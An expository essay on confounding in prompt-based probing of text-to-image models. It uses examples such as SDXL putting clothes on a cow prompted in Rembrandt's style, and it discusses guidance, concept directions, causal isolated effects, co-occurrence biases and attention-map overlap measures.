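# Confounding in Concept Elicitation from Text Prompts, and Control Prompt Sets

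## How a prompt becomes an image, and how prompts are used to study a model

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Researchers often study what such a model has learned by adding a concept to the prompt and looking at how the picture changes. *The Cow of Rembrandt* (Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti, 2025) studies artistic styles this way, and one of its prompts was "A cow with Rembrandt style". For this prompt, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an open model from Stability AI, generated a picture of a cow wearing clothes.

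The prompt did not mention clothes. Ferrara and colleagues point out that training gives a model of this kind no explicit information about where content ends and style begins. Someone who takes style to mean brushwork, colour and light, however, will see the clothes as an extra that came in with the painter's name.

This way of studying a model is called prompt-based probing. The concept the researcher wants to elicit, here Rembrandt's style, is the target concept, and a change in any other attribute is an off-target change. Confounding occurs when the target concept and an off-target change appear together, and the researcher cannot tell how much of the difference between two pictures is due to the style. To find out, the researcher can compare against pictures from control prompts, which include the suspected off-target attributes (clothes, say, or a dark interior) but not the target concept.

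How clothes can get from a painter's name onto a cow depends on how the model works.

### From prompt to picture

SDXL is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, proposed. In training, a program takes a captioned image, adds a random amount of noise to it, and has a neural network predict the noise from the spoiled image and the caption. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error

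‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise that the program added, z_t is the image with noise at level t, c is the encoded caption and ε_θ is the network's prediction. After enough of this, the network can start from nothing but noise. It predicts the noise in its input, a sampling routine removes part of it, and the cycle repeats; Ferrara and colleagues used 30 such steps per picture. "Latent" refers to a saving in computation. The steps run on a compressed version of the image, which for SDXL is a grid of 128 by 128 cells, and a decoder expands the result to full size at the end.

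The prompt reaches this network through a text encoder, a language network that turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, or list of numbers. SDXL has two encoders, both of a type called CLIP (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*). OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts (Liu and Chilton, 2021, *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*), with an objective that pulls the vectors of a matching pair together. So even before image generation starts, the vector for a painter's name probably reflects the kind of picture that appeared with that name in the training data. Podell and colleagues suspect that the encoders cause a known fault of their model called "concept bleeding". For example, a prompt for a penguin with a blue hat and red gloves produced a penguin with a red hat and blue gloves. They tentatively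 suggest that the encoders learned to compress a whole text into a single token, which may not preserve which adjective belongs to which noun.

A random number generator produces the starting noise, and a number called the seed determines its output. The same prompt, seed and settings give the same picture, while a different seed changes the picture in fairly regular ways. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop (2024)* covers about 46 million images from two models, generated with the same 1,024 seeds for every prompt. A classifier given only a finished image could identify its seed with over 99.9% accuracy. Some seeds tended to produce grey pictures, and others tended to produce borders or white skies. The seed also influenced the position and size of the main object. Anyone who compares one picture from each of two prompts, made with different seeds, is therefore also comparing the seeds.

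Words and image meet in the cross-attention layers, which run at every denoising step. Each location in the image supplies a query vector, and each token in the prompt supplies a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d the length of a key, the layer computes

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = M·V

The softmax makes the weights at each location positive and sum to one, so the entry M_ij is token j's share of what location i receives. A location whose query resembles the key for "cow" takes in mostly the value for "cow". Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted these weights for Google's Imagen model and found that the pixels of a bear attended mostly to the word "bear". They also found that the layout of the picture was settled in the early steps.

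The formula lets any location in the image draw on a style word for any feature, not just brushwork. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) added up the attention weights over all layers and steps to get one heat map per word, and then tried a prompt for a rusty shovel in a clean shed. The map for "rusty" spread well beyond the shovel. When they changed the adjective to "metallic" or "wooden" and kept the layout fixed, the shed turned grey or wooden too. They showed this for only three prompts, which is enough to establish that it happens but gives little evidence of how often. In the Rembrandt picture, the heat map for the style words included the cow's clothing.

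### Guidance

A diffusion model left to itself follows its prompt rather loosely. The standard correction is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the program drops the caption at random (10% of the time is typical), so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At generation time the sampler combines the predictions:

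ε̃(z, c) = (1 + w)·ε(z, c) − w·ε(z)

Here ε(z, c) is the prediction with the prompt, ε(z) the prediction without it, and w the guidance strength. It's easier to see what this does after a rearrangement:

ε̃(z, c) = ε(z, c) + w·[ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

The bracket contains everything that the prompt changes, and guidance adds w times the bracket. If the prompt changes the brushwork and also puts clothes on the cow, guidance multiplies both changes by w.

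A rough calculation illustrates how large this effect can be. In the idealised case, guidance reweights each picture by the factor [p(picture | prompt) / p(picture)]^w, which favours pictures that the prompt makes unusually probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clothed animals make up 30% of pictures with the prompt and 10% without it, and that nothing else varies. The clothed share then rises to about 62% at w = 1 and about 86% at w = 2. Real samplers follow this rule only approximately, because the network's two predictions are estimates and may not be consistent with each other as exact probabilities would be. The shift towards the pictures favoured by the prompt still agrees with the loss of variety that Ho and Salimans describe as guidance grows stronger.

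Common settings are much higher than 2. Many programs use a scale λ that equals 1 + w. *Generative Models (2026)* explains that the prompt has no effect when λ = 0, and that above 1 the sampler moves away from the unprompted prediction. Tang and colleagues kept the Stable Diffusion default of 7.5.

### Newer models

Much of the research on confounding uses Stable Diffusion models, whose denoising network is a U-Net (a network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it again) with separate cross-attention layers. The field has largely moved to other designs. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) describes FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer in which text and image are both sequences of tokens that interact through joint attention. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) also classes Z-Image and Qwen-Image as diffusion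 transformers, and describes a second family, autoregressive models, which generate an image token by token, much as a language model generates text. The text still influences the whole image in these designs, so confounding remains a problem even in models without separate cross-attention layers.

Commercial systems can add material before the image model starts. Alibaba's team made one demonstration poster for Qwen-Image-2.0 by having a language model expand a short input into a longer prompt, according to The Decoder's article on the model's release. Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that Images 2.6 has a setting for how much the model plans a scene before generating it. A hat in a picture from such a system might come from the image model's training, or from an added sentence about hats that the user never saw. Studies that need attention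 maps or other internal quantities have to use open models.

### What a prompt can elicit

Researchers use "concept" for almost any attribute that a person can name and look for in a picture. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025) covers objects, ages, clothing, actions, colours, weather and styles, with each concept placed in eight contexts, for about 800 descriptions in total. Style is a difficult case because it has no agreed definition and some of its usual components, such as composition and perspective, overlap with content.

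A concept in the prompt can show up as a visible attribute of the output, like the clothes on the cow. It can also show up inside the network as a pattern of activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. A researcher who wants to find the pattern for a concept usually starts with pairs of prompts. Konovalova and colleagues give the example of "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". They run the model on n such pairs, record the activations h⁻ without the concept and h⁺ with it, and average the differences:

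v = (1/n) · Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

The vector v is a concept direction. Adding a multiple of it to the activations during generation should push pictures towards cyberpunk, and subtracting it should push them away. This difference of averages was the most widely used way to get a direction in work on language models, according to *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs (2025)*.

According to *One Token Can Be Enough (2026)*, the difference approximately isolates the target on the condition that the other components have similar averages in both groups of prompts. If Rembrandt's name shifts the activations by s for style and, on average, by k for clothes, and the shifts simply add, then v = s + k. Using many different animals cancels whatever is peculiar to elephants or cows, but it doesn't remove k, because the painter's name is in every h⁺ prompt and in none of the h⁻ prompts.

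It is not always obvious whether a change in an image is off-target, because that depends on which concept the researcher decided to target beforehand. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for formal versus colloquial language from text alone, then added it while the same model was generating images. People and rooms looked more formal. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that text and images share a concept of formality. A researcher who had meant to target only formality of wording would have to call the same change off-target.

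### The steps of prompt-based probing

Stripped down, the procedure goes like this:

1. Choose a target concept and decide what would count as seeing it.
2. Write a base prompt and a concept prompt that adds the target to it.
3. Generate pictures from both prompts over many seeds.
4. Record visible attributes, activations or both.
5. Compare the two groups.

Off-target changes enter at step 2. The researcher adds a word to add a concept, but the model receives the word with all its associations. Liu and Chilton found a clear example in 2021, using an image generator older than the current diffusion models. They asked for pictures in the style of mola, a Latin American folk art, and got fish, because mola is also the name of a fish.

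Later steps can hide or expose the problem, but they cannot undo it. Sammani and colleagues start from prompts such as "a realistic photo of a person", add "old", and have a vision-language model check whether the person in the result is old. They average over seeds and replace any starting noise that would have produced an old person even without the added word. These precautions suit their purpose, which is to find out how late in the denoising a concept can still get into the picture. But the check covers only whether the person is old, so the score would be the same if "old" also brought in a cardigan and a darker room.

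Using many seeds at step 3 averages out random variation between images. Liu and Chilton had two annotators look for images that were clearly better or worse than their neighbours. Changing the seed produced a significant number of these images, but rephrasing the prompt with the same keywords did not. This is weak evidence that phrasing is harmless, because the annotators barely agreed and were judging quality. Using more seeds cannot average out a change that the concept word brings every time.

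Reusing the same seed for both prompts is sensible, but it preserves less of the image than one might hope. When Hertz and colleagues kept the seed and changed "lemon cake" to another kind of cake, the new picture had a different structure, and adding "white" to "dog" often changed the dog's shape. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, however, reports that an object's position, size and depth stay much the same for a given seed when only an adjective changes. The two studies used different models and measurements. Both findings probably hold, with the seed partly determining where the dog stands and how big it is, but having much less influence on which particular dog appears.

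Style is particularly hard to isolate because of its timing. Sammani and colleagues found that style, like weather and time of day, must enter early in the denoising to appear at all, whereas age and gender can enter later. The layout also settles during the early steps, so a style word can change where everything else in the image goes.

This matters most for interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a network represent. Researchers label a neuron, a direction or an attention map themselves, usually based on the prompts that made it respond, so any confounding in the prompts carries over into the label. A part labeled "Rembrandt's style" may really represent hats, faces or oil paint, or some blend of them.

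The label has practical consequences too. Konovalova and colleagues subtract concept directions to suppress nudity, particular characters and styles, and they weaken the subtraction when a prompt has little to do with the concept. This protects unrelated prompts but doesn't change what the direction contains, so subtracting a style direction that includes hats would remove hats along with the style. Making a plain picture look like a Rembrandt by adding the direction doesn't confirm the label either, because a mixture of oil paint and hats would have the same effect.

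## Why naming one concept changes others

A caption mentions only a few of the things in a picture. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) builds a formal account of text-to-image models on this fact. In its idealised setup, someone looks at a picture, notices some of its attributes and writes a caption x. A model trained on many such pairs learns the reverse step, from a caption to the pictures that could have led someone to write it.

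Let Z be the target concept (style, say) and W all the other concepts, such as clothes, setting and lighting. A prompt x gives a probability to every combination of their values, and the picture comes from the mixture

p(picture | x) = Σ p(picture | z, w) · p(z, w | x)

where the sum runs over all values z and w. The term p(z, w | x) is the prompt's concept distribution, and it includes concepts that the prompt doesn't mention. For example, "a nurse" makes a hospital background likely. "A person" leaves the sex of the person open, but when Wang and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a portrait of a mathematician, they got almost nothing but men.

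Adding a painter's name to a prompt replaces one concept distribution with another. The comparison isolates style only if the prompts differ in Z and agree on everything else:

p(z, w | x_j) = p_j(z) · p(w), with the same p(w) for every prompt x_j

Wang and colleagues' editing method, concept algebra, uses prompts of this kind, and they think such prompts are often not too hard to write. That seems optimistic. Even one of their own pairs, "a man" and "a woman", probably shifts p(w) somewhat, because men and women in captioned photographs presumably differ in clothes and hair length.

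### An example with hats

Suppose that hats appear in 80% of one painter's captioned pictures and in 20% of everybody else's, and that a model has learned both shares exactly. A researcher wants to know how much the painter's style darkens a picture. Without the style or a hat, 30% of a picture is dark. The style adds 10 percentage points and a hat adds 15. (All of these numbers are invented.) The averages are then

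- with the painter's name: 30 + 10 + 0.8 × 15 = 52
- without it: 30 + 0.2 × 15 = 33

The researcher sees a difference of 19 points, of which 10 come from the style and 9 from hats. Attributing all 19 to the style would nearly double the estimate of its effect.

Guidance makes this worse. If 20% of unprompted pictures also have hats, a guidance strength of 1 raises the share of the painter's pictures with hats from 80% to about 98%, according to the idealised reweighting formula given earlier. The share for the other prompt stays at 20%. Hats then account for about 12 points of the difference, more than the style does.

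### The effect of the words and the effect of the concept

Comparing two prompts over random seeds is a randomised experiment. The researcher chooses the prompts, the seeds are random, and nothing outside the experiment can influence both the choice of prompt and the picture. The experiment therefore identifies the effect of the wording, which is how the pictures change when one string of words replaces another. With 200 seeds per prompt and no guidance, the estimated 60-point gap in hats has a standard error of 4 points, which more seeds will reduce.

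The 19-point difference does not isolate the effect of the concept, because changing the prompt's wording changes several things at once. Even with a million seeds, we could not tell how much of the difference comes from style and how much from hats.

The painter's name brought in the hats, so they are part of the treatment or a consequence of it. They are therefore not a confounder in the textbook sense, which is a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. But the researcher still makes the mistake familiar from confounding, which is to attribute the combined effect of two causes to one of them.

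Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, address the same problem for texts read by people. Giving texts to readers at random removes any confounding from outside the text. But if texts with factual errors also tend to be inflammatory, the estimated effect of the errors will include some of the effect of the inflammatory language. They therefore define an isolated effect as the average difference the target attribute makes when the rest of the text follows one fixed distribution, P*, with and without the attribute. P* is essentially the shared p(w) that Wang and colleagues require.

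The choice of P* can change the style effect. Suppose that a hat adds 15 points of darkness in an ordinary picture but 25 in the painter's style, perhaps because this painter lets the brim shade the face. The raw difference between the prompts is now 27 points. If 20% of the pictures in each group have hats, the style effect is 12 points, and if 80% do, it is 18. Both figures are correct, so a researcher who reports "the effect of the style" has to say which mixture of hats and bare heads it applies to.

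Can the researcher just record the hats and adjust for them? In the invented case, yes, because hats are the only other thing that varies. Real prompts also change attributes that nobody recorded. Lin and colleagues give a bound on the resulting error:

(bias)² ≤ σ² · ν² · C_Y² · C_D²

Here σ² is the squared error that remains when the analyst predicts the outcome from the recorded attributes, and ν² is the average squared weight the adjustment gives an observation. C_Y and C_D are the analyst's assumptions about how much the missing attributes would explain. Describing the rest of the text more fully tends to lower σ², but it can also raise ν², because a detailed enough description nearly reveals whether the target is present. A researcher who records hats, beards, lace collars and candlelight may find that every picture with all four came from the painter's prompt. Those pictures then have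 no comparison cases, and reweighting cannot supply them.

### Where the extra concepts come from

Other concepts can change along with the target for three reasons: they occur with it in the training captions and pictures, the prompt leaves out a detail that the model has to fill in, or their meanings overlap with the target's.

Co-occurrence is the best-measured explanation. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender of people in a public dataset of about 400 million captioned images. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated the share of images showing women among those whose captions contain the word. They then had two early Stable Diffusion models generate pictures of each category, aiming for 100 usable pictures, and calculated the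 same share. A linear fit predicting the share in the generated pictures from the share in the dataset explained 64% of the variation between categories for one model and 63% for the other.

That is a strong relation for such a crude predictor, but it is still a correlation, since nobody retrained the models on rebalanced data. The models had also been trained on subsets of a larger, related dataset. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only one to three more percentage points. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that some of the rest comes from indirect links, in which a word picks up an association from other words that often appear beside it. Similarly, a painter's name could bring in hats through its association with "portrait" or "seventeenth century". Their results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive, because too few of the categories appeared often enough with people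 who were not white.

The same influence can affect the text encoder. According to *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025), CLIP's accuracy on a pair of concepts correlates strongly with the pair's pointwise mutual information in the training captions. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of p(a, b) / [p(a) · p(b)], and is zero when two words appear together as often as chance would predict.

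Attention maps show what a single word is associated with. In *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, a paper for the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues looked at the map for "howling" in the prompt "a howling wolf". It covered the wolf's mouth and also the moon, which the prompt does not mention. The map for "dragon" likewise covered flames.

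A picture has to be more specific than its prompt: a cookie in a picture must have some shape, even if the prompt doesn't mention one. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) measured how models fill in such details, using 100 everyday concepts, 12 models and 60,000 pictures per model. A vision-language model answered questions about each picture, such as what shape the cookie was, and the spread of answers was scored from 0 (always the same) to 1 (all answers equally common). Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 0.64, and the newer FLUX.1-dev averaged 0.47. In one case, 98% of the cookies were round. FLUX.1-dev's princesses at a children's party were consistently white and wore a dress and a tiara.

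Rassin and colleagues trace these defaults to what people leave out of captions. Hardly anyone writes "yellow banana" under a picture of a yellow banana, so "banana" alone comes to stand for yellow ones. To check this, the researchers collected real captions that named a concept but not the attribute, and had three older Stable Diffusion models generate pictures from them. The frequencies of attribute values in the generated pictures correlated with those in the original pictures at 0.73 to 0.88, and at 0.61 to 0.72 with new prompts. The defaults are therefore also a form of co-occurrence, but a researcher can often override one by stating the detail.

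*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) classes any attribute that the prompt does not imply as an "attribute hallucination", such as when a prompt for a doctor produces a man in a white coat. This definition is hard to apply to a single picture, because the doctor has to wear something. Clothing can be neutral only across a set of pictures, where it can vary.

A default does no harm to a comparison as long as it stays put. If both prompts produce round cookies, shape cancels out, although the result then applies only to round cookies. Trouble starts when the target switches the default. A plain prompt for a portrait might produce modern clothes, and the same prompt with a seventeenth-century painter's name might produce a ruff. Neither prompt mentions clothes. (Language models fill gaps in a similar way when they stand in for people in simulated experiments.)

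Details that the prompt leaves out also seem to settle at different times during generation. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) trained a language model to answer questions about a finished picture from Stable Diffusion 3.5's activations partway through generation. Many of the questions were about details missing from the prompt, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was only "capital letter a". Answers about clothing, hair and colour improved a lot between steps 6 and 21 of 28, while answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint did not get much better. An early wrong answer doesn't prove that the detail was still undecided, since the activations may have contained the information in a form that the language model could not use. But the results agree with the earlier evidence on layout, and they suggest that clothing,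 which a painter's name can also influence, settles later.

### Is a costume part of a style?

Some concepts overlap in meaning, and better data would not remove this kind of confounding. In one prompt, Ferrara and colleagues asked for a giraffe in the style of Analytical Cubism. Cubist painters broke up the shapes of the things they painted, so it would be odd to call the change in the giraffe's outline off-target. Concepts that look independent can also overlap. In Wang and colleagues' terms, species and sex are not causally separable, because being male looks different in a deer and in a human.

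Composition and costume are harder to classify as content or style. Ferrara and colleagues point out that computer vision has traditionally treated the two as independent, and on that view a hat is content. This conveniently lets a researcher ask for the same scene in ten styles and count every change in the scene as an error, but it has less support as a theory of art. In *The Status of Style*, Goodman (1975) rejects the formula that subject is what is said and style is how it is said. Architecture and most music have styles but no subject. Even when a work does say something, he argues, some features of its style belong to what is said rather than how it is said.

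*Goodman on the concept of style* (2000) summarises Goodman's proposal that style works like a signature, made up of the characteristic ways in which a work functions as a symbol, and raises conceptual difficulties for it. If something like this proposal is right, a painter's habit of dressing sitters in hats could belong to the style as much as the brushwork does. Work on text-to-image systems commonly leaves style undefined, and so leaves this question open, according to *Copying style, Extracting value* (2024), a study of illustrators' views.

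The same disagreement exists in causal inference, and Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael have worked on both sides of it. *Text-Transport* (2023), which came out the year before their paper on isolated effects, estimates what they call the natural effect, which includes the effects of correlated attributes. Its example is optimism in a text, which nearly always appears with positive emotion. If the positive emotion is removed, it is hard to say what the remaining effect of "optimism" means. The case for the isolated effect is that the natural one gives no guidance on what to change. If readers dislike texts that are both inaccurate and inflammatory, an editor needs to know which of the two to fix.

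Whether an attribute of a picture counts as part of a painter's style or as a confounder depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what users get when they type a painter's name should count hats as part of the style, because users will get them. A researcher looking for the part of a network that represents brushwork should treat hats as a confounder. An art historian might ask whether a model has learned how the painter arranges figures, in which case composition is the target and brushwork is a confounder. The word "style" doesn't distinguish between these questions, so a study has to list the attributes it counts.

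### The pull of common combinations

The extra concepts discussed so far fill in details that the prompt leaves unspecified. They can also displace something the prompt explicitly asks for, which matters when someone tries to remove a hat by writing "bareheaded".

The standard early example is the prompt "a tea cup of iced coke". In October 2023, Midjourney, DALL·E 3 and SDXL all put the coke in a glass. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, called this problem Latent Concept Misalignment. One named concept (iced coke) brings in a concept the prompt never mentions (the glass), which displaces another named concept (the tea cup). To find more cases, they had GPT-3.5 propose 499 unlikely pairs of concepts, generated 20 pictures for each pair and checked them all by hand. For 272 pairs, all 20 pictures were wrong, and 173 of those pairs fit the pattern of an unnamed third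 concept.

These figures are weak evidence of how often unusual prompts fail, because Zhao and colleagues searched for failures and kept the worst. But the 20 pictures came from five differently worded prompts, so chance or one unlucky phrasing doesn't explain the failures. DALL·E 3 later produced at least one correct picture for more than half of the 173 pairs. In July 2024, new versions of the main models still failed on the tea cup unless GPT-4 expanded the prompt first.

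Huberman and colleagues generalise this pattern as contextual contradiction. Concept A contextually contradicts concept B if the model associates A with a concept C that is incompatible with B. For example, a butterfly can sit in a beehive, but the model associates butterflies with flowers, so it tends to draw the butterfly on a flower. Given "a woman writing with a dart", FLUX.1-dev drew a pen. Both "writing" and "dart" attended to the area around her hand, where "writing" dominated.

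Their most telling demonstration changes the prompt partway through generation. A prompt for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday produced a night scene with a moon. When they used "dog" and "bird" for the early steps and then switched to the wolf and the bat, the picture showed daylight and the right animals. Both versions asked for midday, so the night must have come from the animals' names during the early steps. This is one example, but the method built on it also improved average results. On 40 contradictory prompts, it raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 57 to 66, with GPT-4o rating how well each picture matched its prompt on a scale from 20 to 100. On 100 especially hard prompts from an existing collection, the score rose from 44 to 62.

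*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, June 2026) presents the broadest test of more recent models, a benchmark of 1,092 scenarios based on school-level science and social studies. Each scenario has three prompts. The first describes an ordinary situation. The second changes a law of nature or society and says what the picture should show as a result. The third makes the same change but leaves the model to work out the result. Vision-language models scored the pictures from 14 systems on a scale from 0 to 1. Lei and colleagues separately tested ten open models on 113 of the rare pairs from Zhao and colleagues' collection, each matched with a common pair.

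| Model | Ordinary scenario | Changed law, result stated | Changed law, result not stated | Common pairs | Rare pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 | not tested | not tested |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 | not tested | not tested |

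All 14 systems scored lower when the law changed, even when the prompt spelled out the result. The closed commercial systems lost 0.26 to 0.28 and the open ones 0.39 to 0.51. The 14 do not include newer systems such as OpenAI's Images 2.6. The scoring slightly exaggerates the drop, because a system that fails the ordinary version of a scenario automatically gets zero on the changed versions.

Common combinations don't explain the whole drop. Rare pairs lowered the open models' scores by only 0.07 to 0.15, far less than changed laws did. On a simpler test with abstract symbols, these models scored between 0.19 and 0.61 even under ordinary rules, so much of their trouble seems to be with following rules at all. The scores for rare pairs also suggest a lot of progress since 2023, when SDXL failed on every attempt at pairs from the same collection. The size of the improvement is uncertain, though,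 because the two studies worded their prompts and scored their pictures differently.

Lei and colleagues also kept the changed law but replaced the key nouns in the stated result with descriptions. Scores rose for all ten open models, by 0.01 to 0.09, with the largest gain for FLUX.2-dev. The analogue for style is to describe thick paint and strong side light instead of naming the painter. Judging by these gains, doing so might remove some of the name's associations, but probably not most of them, and the description would add its own.

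## What artist and style names bring into a picture

The cow in clothes came from an experiment in which Ferrara and colleagues combined 80 everyday objects with 50 styles (23 artists and 27 art movements). They phrased each combination in four ways: "a painting of a cow in the Rembrandt style", "a Rembrandt painting of a cow", "a cow in the Rembrandt style" and "a cow with Rembrandt style". This gave 16,000 prompts for SDXL. They left out all other descriptive words so that only the object, the style and the phrasing varied.

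One study measured whether the object word and the style word in a prompt influenced different parts of the picture. It used this as a test of whether the model keeps the object and the style apart, which can't be observed directly.

### Mapping the influence of a word

The measurement uses DAAM, the heat-map method of Tang and colleagues. The cross-attention layers work at several resolutions, so DAAM first enlarges all the weights to the size of the picture and then adds them up:

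D_k(x, y) = Σ F_k(x, y)

Here F_k(x, y) is the weight that word k receives at the point (x, y) in one attention head (each layer has several in parallel). The sum runs over all heads, layers and denoising steps. A threshold then turns the map into a mask. In their main analysis, Ferrara and colleagues scaled each map to values between 0 and 1 and counted a point as influenced by the word if its value was at least 0.4.

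There is decent evidence that such masks find objects. Tang and colleagues outlined the objects in 200 Stable Diffusion 2.0 pictures by hand and compared the outlined areas with the masks using intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area two masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers, so it is 0 for masks that don't overlap and 1 for identical masks. The average was about 0.6, compared with about 0.2 for a mask that covers the whole picture.

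A painter's name has no outline in the picture, so its attention map can't be checked against one. For words that are hard to outline, Tang and colleagues asked people whether the maps looked reasonable, and the typical rating for adjectives, verbs and proper nouns was around "good". But the words came from captions of everyday photographs, so few of them can have been painters' names, and a map can look reasonable without being right. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) treats the maps as a useful signal but warns against reading them as true object masks. DAAM weights all attention heads equally, and *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) reports better maps from using the heads that respond most to the concept.

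### Overlap between object and style

With a mask for the object (C) and a mask for the style (S), the overlap is

IoU = |C ∩ S| / |C ∪ S|

Suppose a picture has 100 squares, the mask for "cow" covers 40 of them, the mask for "Rembrandt" covers 50, and 30 squares are in both. The two masks together cover 60 squares, so the IoU is 30/60, or 0.5.

That sounds like a lot of overlap, but the masks of unrelated words overlap heavily too. Tang and colleagues found an average IoU of 0.475 for such pairs. Ferrara and colleagues therefore compare the score with a baseline from the same prompt. The baseline is the average IoU over all pairs that consist of either the object or the style and one of the remaining words, such as "cow" and "with". Their final measure is

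Δ = baseline − IoU(object, style)

If the baseline for the example is 0.4, Δ is −0.1. A negative Δ means the object and the style share more of the picture than ordinary pairs of words do, and a positive Δ means they share less.

On average the object and the style overlapped less than the baseline, by 0.64 standard deviations. The difference was statistically significant at every threshold they tried, although with 16,000 prompts even a tiny difference would have been. The object word mostly influenced the object, and the style word mostly influenced the background and textures. Phrasing made little difference, but the choice of object and style made a lot:

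| | Highest average Δ | Lowest average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | giraffe 0.43, banana 0.39, sheep 0.37 | bed 0.04, hot dog 0.04, person 0.03 |
| Artists | Dürer 0.35, Sargent 0.33, Dalí 0.29 | van Gogh 0.12, Kirchner 0.09, Rembrandt −0.07 |
| Movements | New Realism 0.39, Rococo 0.38, Minimalism 0.35 | Abstract Expressionism 0.11, Expressionism 0.09, Baroque 0.07 |

Rembrandt was the only artist with a negative average. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a subject as part of a style if the two appear together often enough. Rembrandt painted many faces, including his own, so his name may add people to a picture as well as his brushwork.

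This is plausible, but their own data support it less clearly than one would like. When the object was a person, Rembrandt's name gave a positive Δ, which they describe as rare for him. They explain it by saying that his name attends strongly to faces and human forms. That should produce more overlap with "person", though, and so a lower Δ. (Perhaps the two words divide the figure between them, with one taking the face and the other the body.)

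A low Δ might instead reflect how the picture is composed and lit, and have little to do with whether the model confuses Rembrandt with people. Ferrara and colleagues observe that figurative movements tend to score high and abstract ones low, yet Baroque, which is figurative and is Rembrandt's own movement, scored lowest of all in the table. They also note that the subject tends to blend into the background in pictures with a lot of overlap, and Baroque painters often let figures fade into darkness.

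### What overlap cannot show

The heat map over the cow's clothes is a good reason to suspect that the painter's name caused them, but it isn't proof. A word's contribution to an image location depends on the word's value vector as well as the attention weight, so the same weight could bring in a coat, brown paint or hardly anything.

CLIP's text encoder also mixes information from earlier words into the vectors of later ones, so the words don't reach the image network independently. In "a cow with Rembrandt style", the vector for "Rembrandt" can already contain something about cows. The stability across templates is somewhat reassuring, because one of the four templates puts the style before the object.

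A more basic problem is that Δ doesn't measure off-target change. One of the 16,000 prompts asked for a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, and the picture contained both a carrot and a woman. The woman is a clear off-target change, but she gives the style word a separate region to attend to, which would tend to reduce the overlap and raise Δ. A style that adds a figure next to the object could therefore score as better separated than one that changes only the object's brushwork.

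Attention maps can also miss a concept that the prompt doesn't name. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, looked for such concepts in Stable Diffusion. They replaced a word's vector with a weighted sum of up to 50 other vectors from the model's vocabulary,

w* = Σ α_i · w_i

and chose the weights α_i so that the sum would reproduce 100 pictures of the original concept. For "painter", the sum included "Monet". When they removed "Monet" and generated a picture again from the same seed, the painting in it disappeared. A heat map for the word "painter" could not have revealed this, since it would have credited everything to "painter".

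Removing an ingredient and generating the image again also tests causation better than looking at where attention falls. But Chefer and colleagues removed "Monet" from a substitute they had built, and the original word may work somewhat differently.

The corresponding test for the cow is to generate images with and without Rembrandt's name, using the same seeds for both prompts, and count how many cows wear clothes. If 60 out of 200 cows wear clothes with the name and 2 out of 200 wear them without it (invented numbers), then adding the name caused nearly all of the clothing, regardless of where the heat maps fall.

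### Pictures with and without the name

Soon after Stable Diffusion was released in August 2022, Witteveen and Andrews (2022), in *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models*, kept the seed fixed, added words to a base prompt and measured how similar the new picture was to the old one. They generated over 15,000 pictures from more than 2,000 prompt variations. The average similarity was 0.66 after adding descriptive words such as adjectives, 0.51 after adding nouns and 0.47 after adding artists' names. On a second measure of similarity, nouns changed the picture slightly more than artists' names did. On both measures, an artist's name changed the picture about as much as adding a new object, even though it's supposed to change only the style.

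These scores measure how much a picture changes, but not what changes. Witteveen and Andrews looked at the pictures and report that an artist's name could change the medium (photograph, oil, watercolour), the colours and often the apparent race of the person. Their examples are portraits of "a beautiful woman" in the styles of many artists. They didn't count how often each change occurred. Medium and colours are arguably part of a style, but it is hard to justify including the sitter's race if the goal is to isolate how an artist painted.

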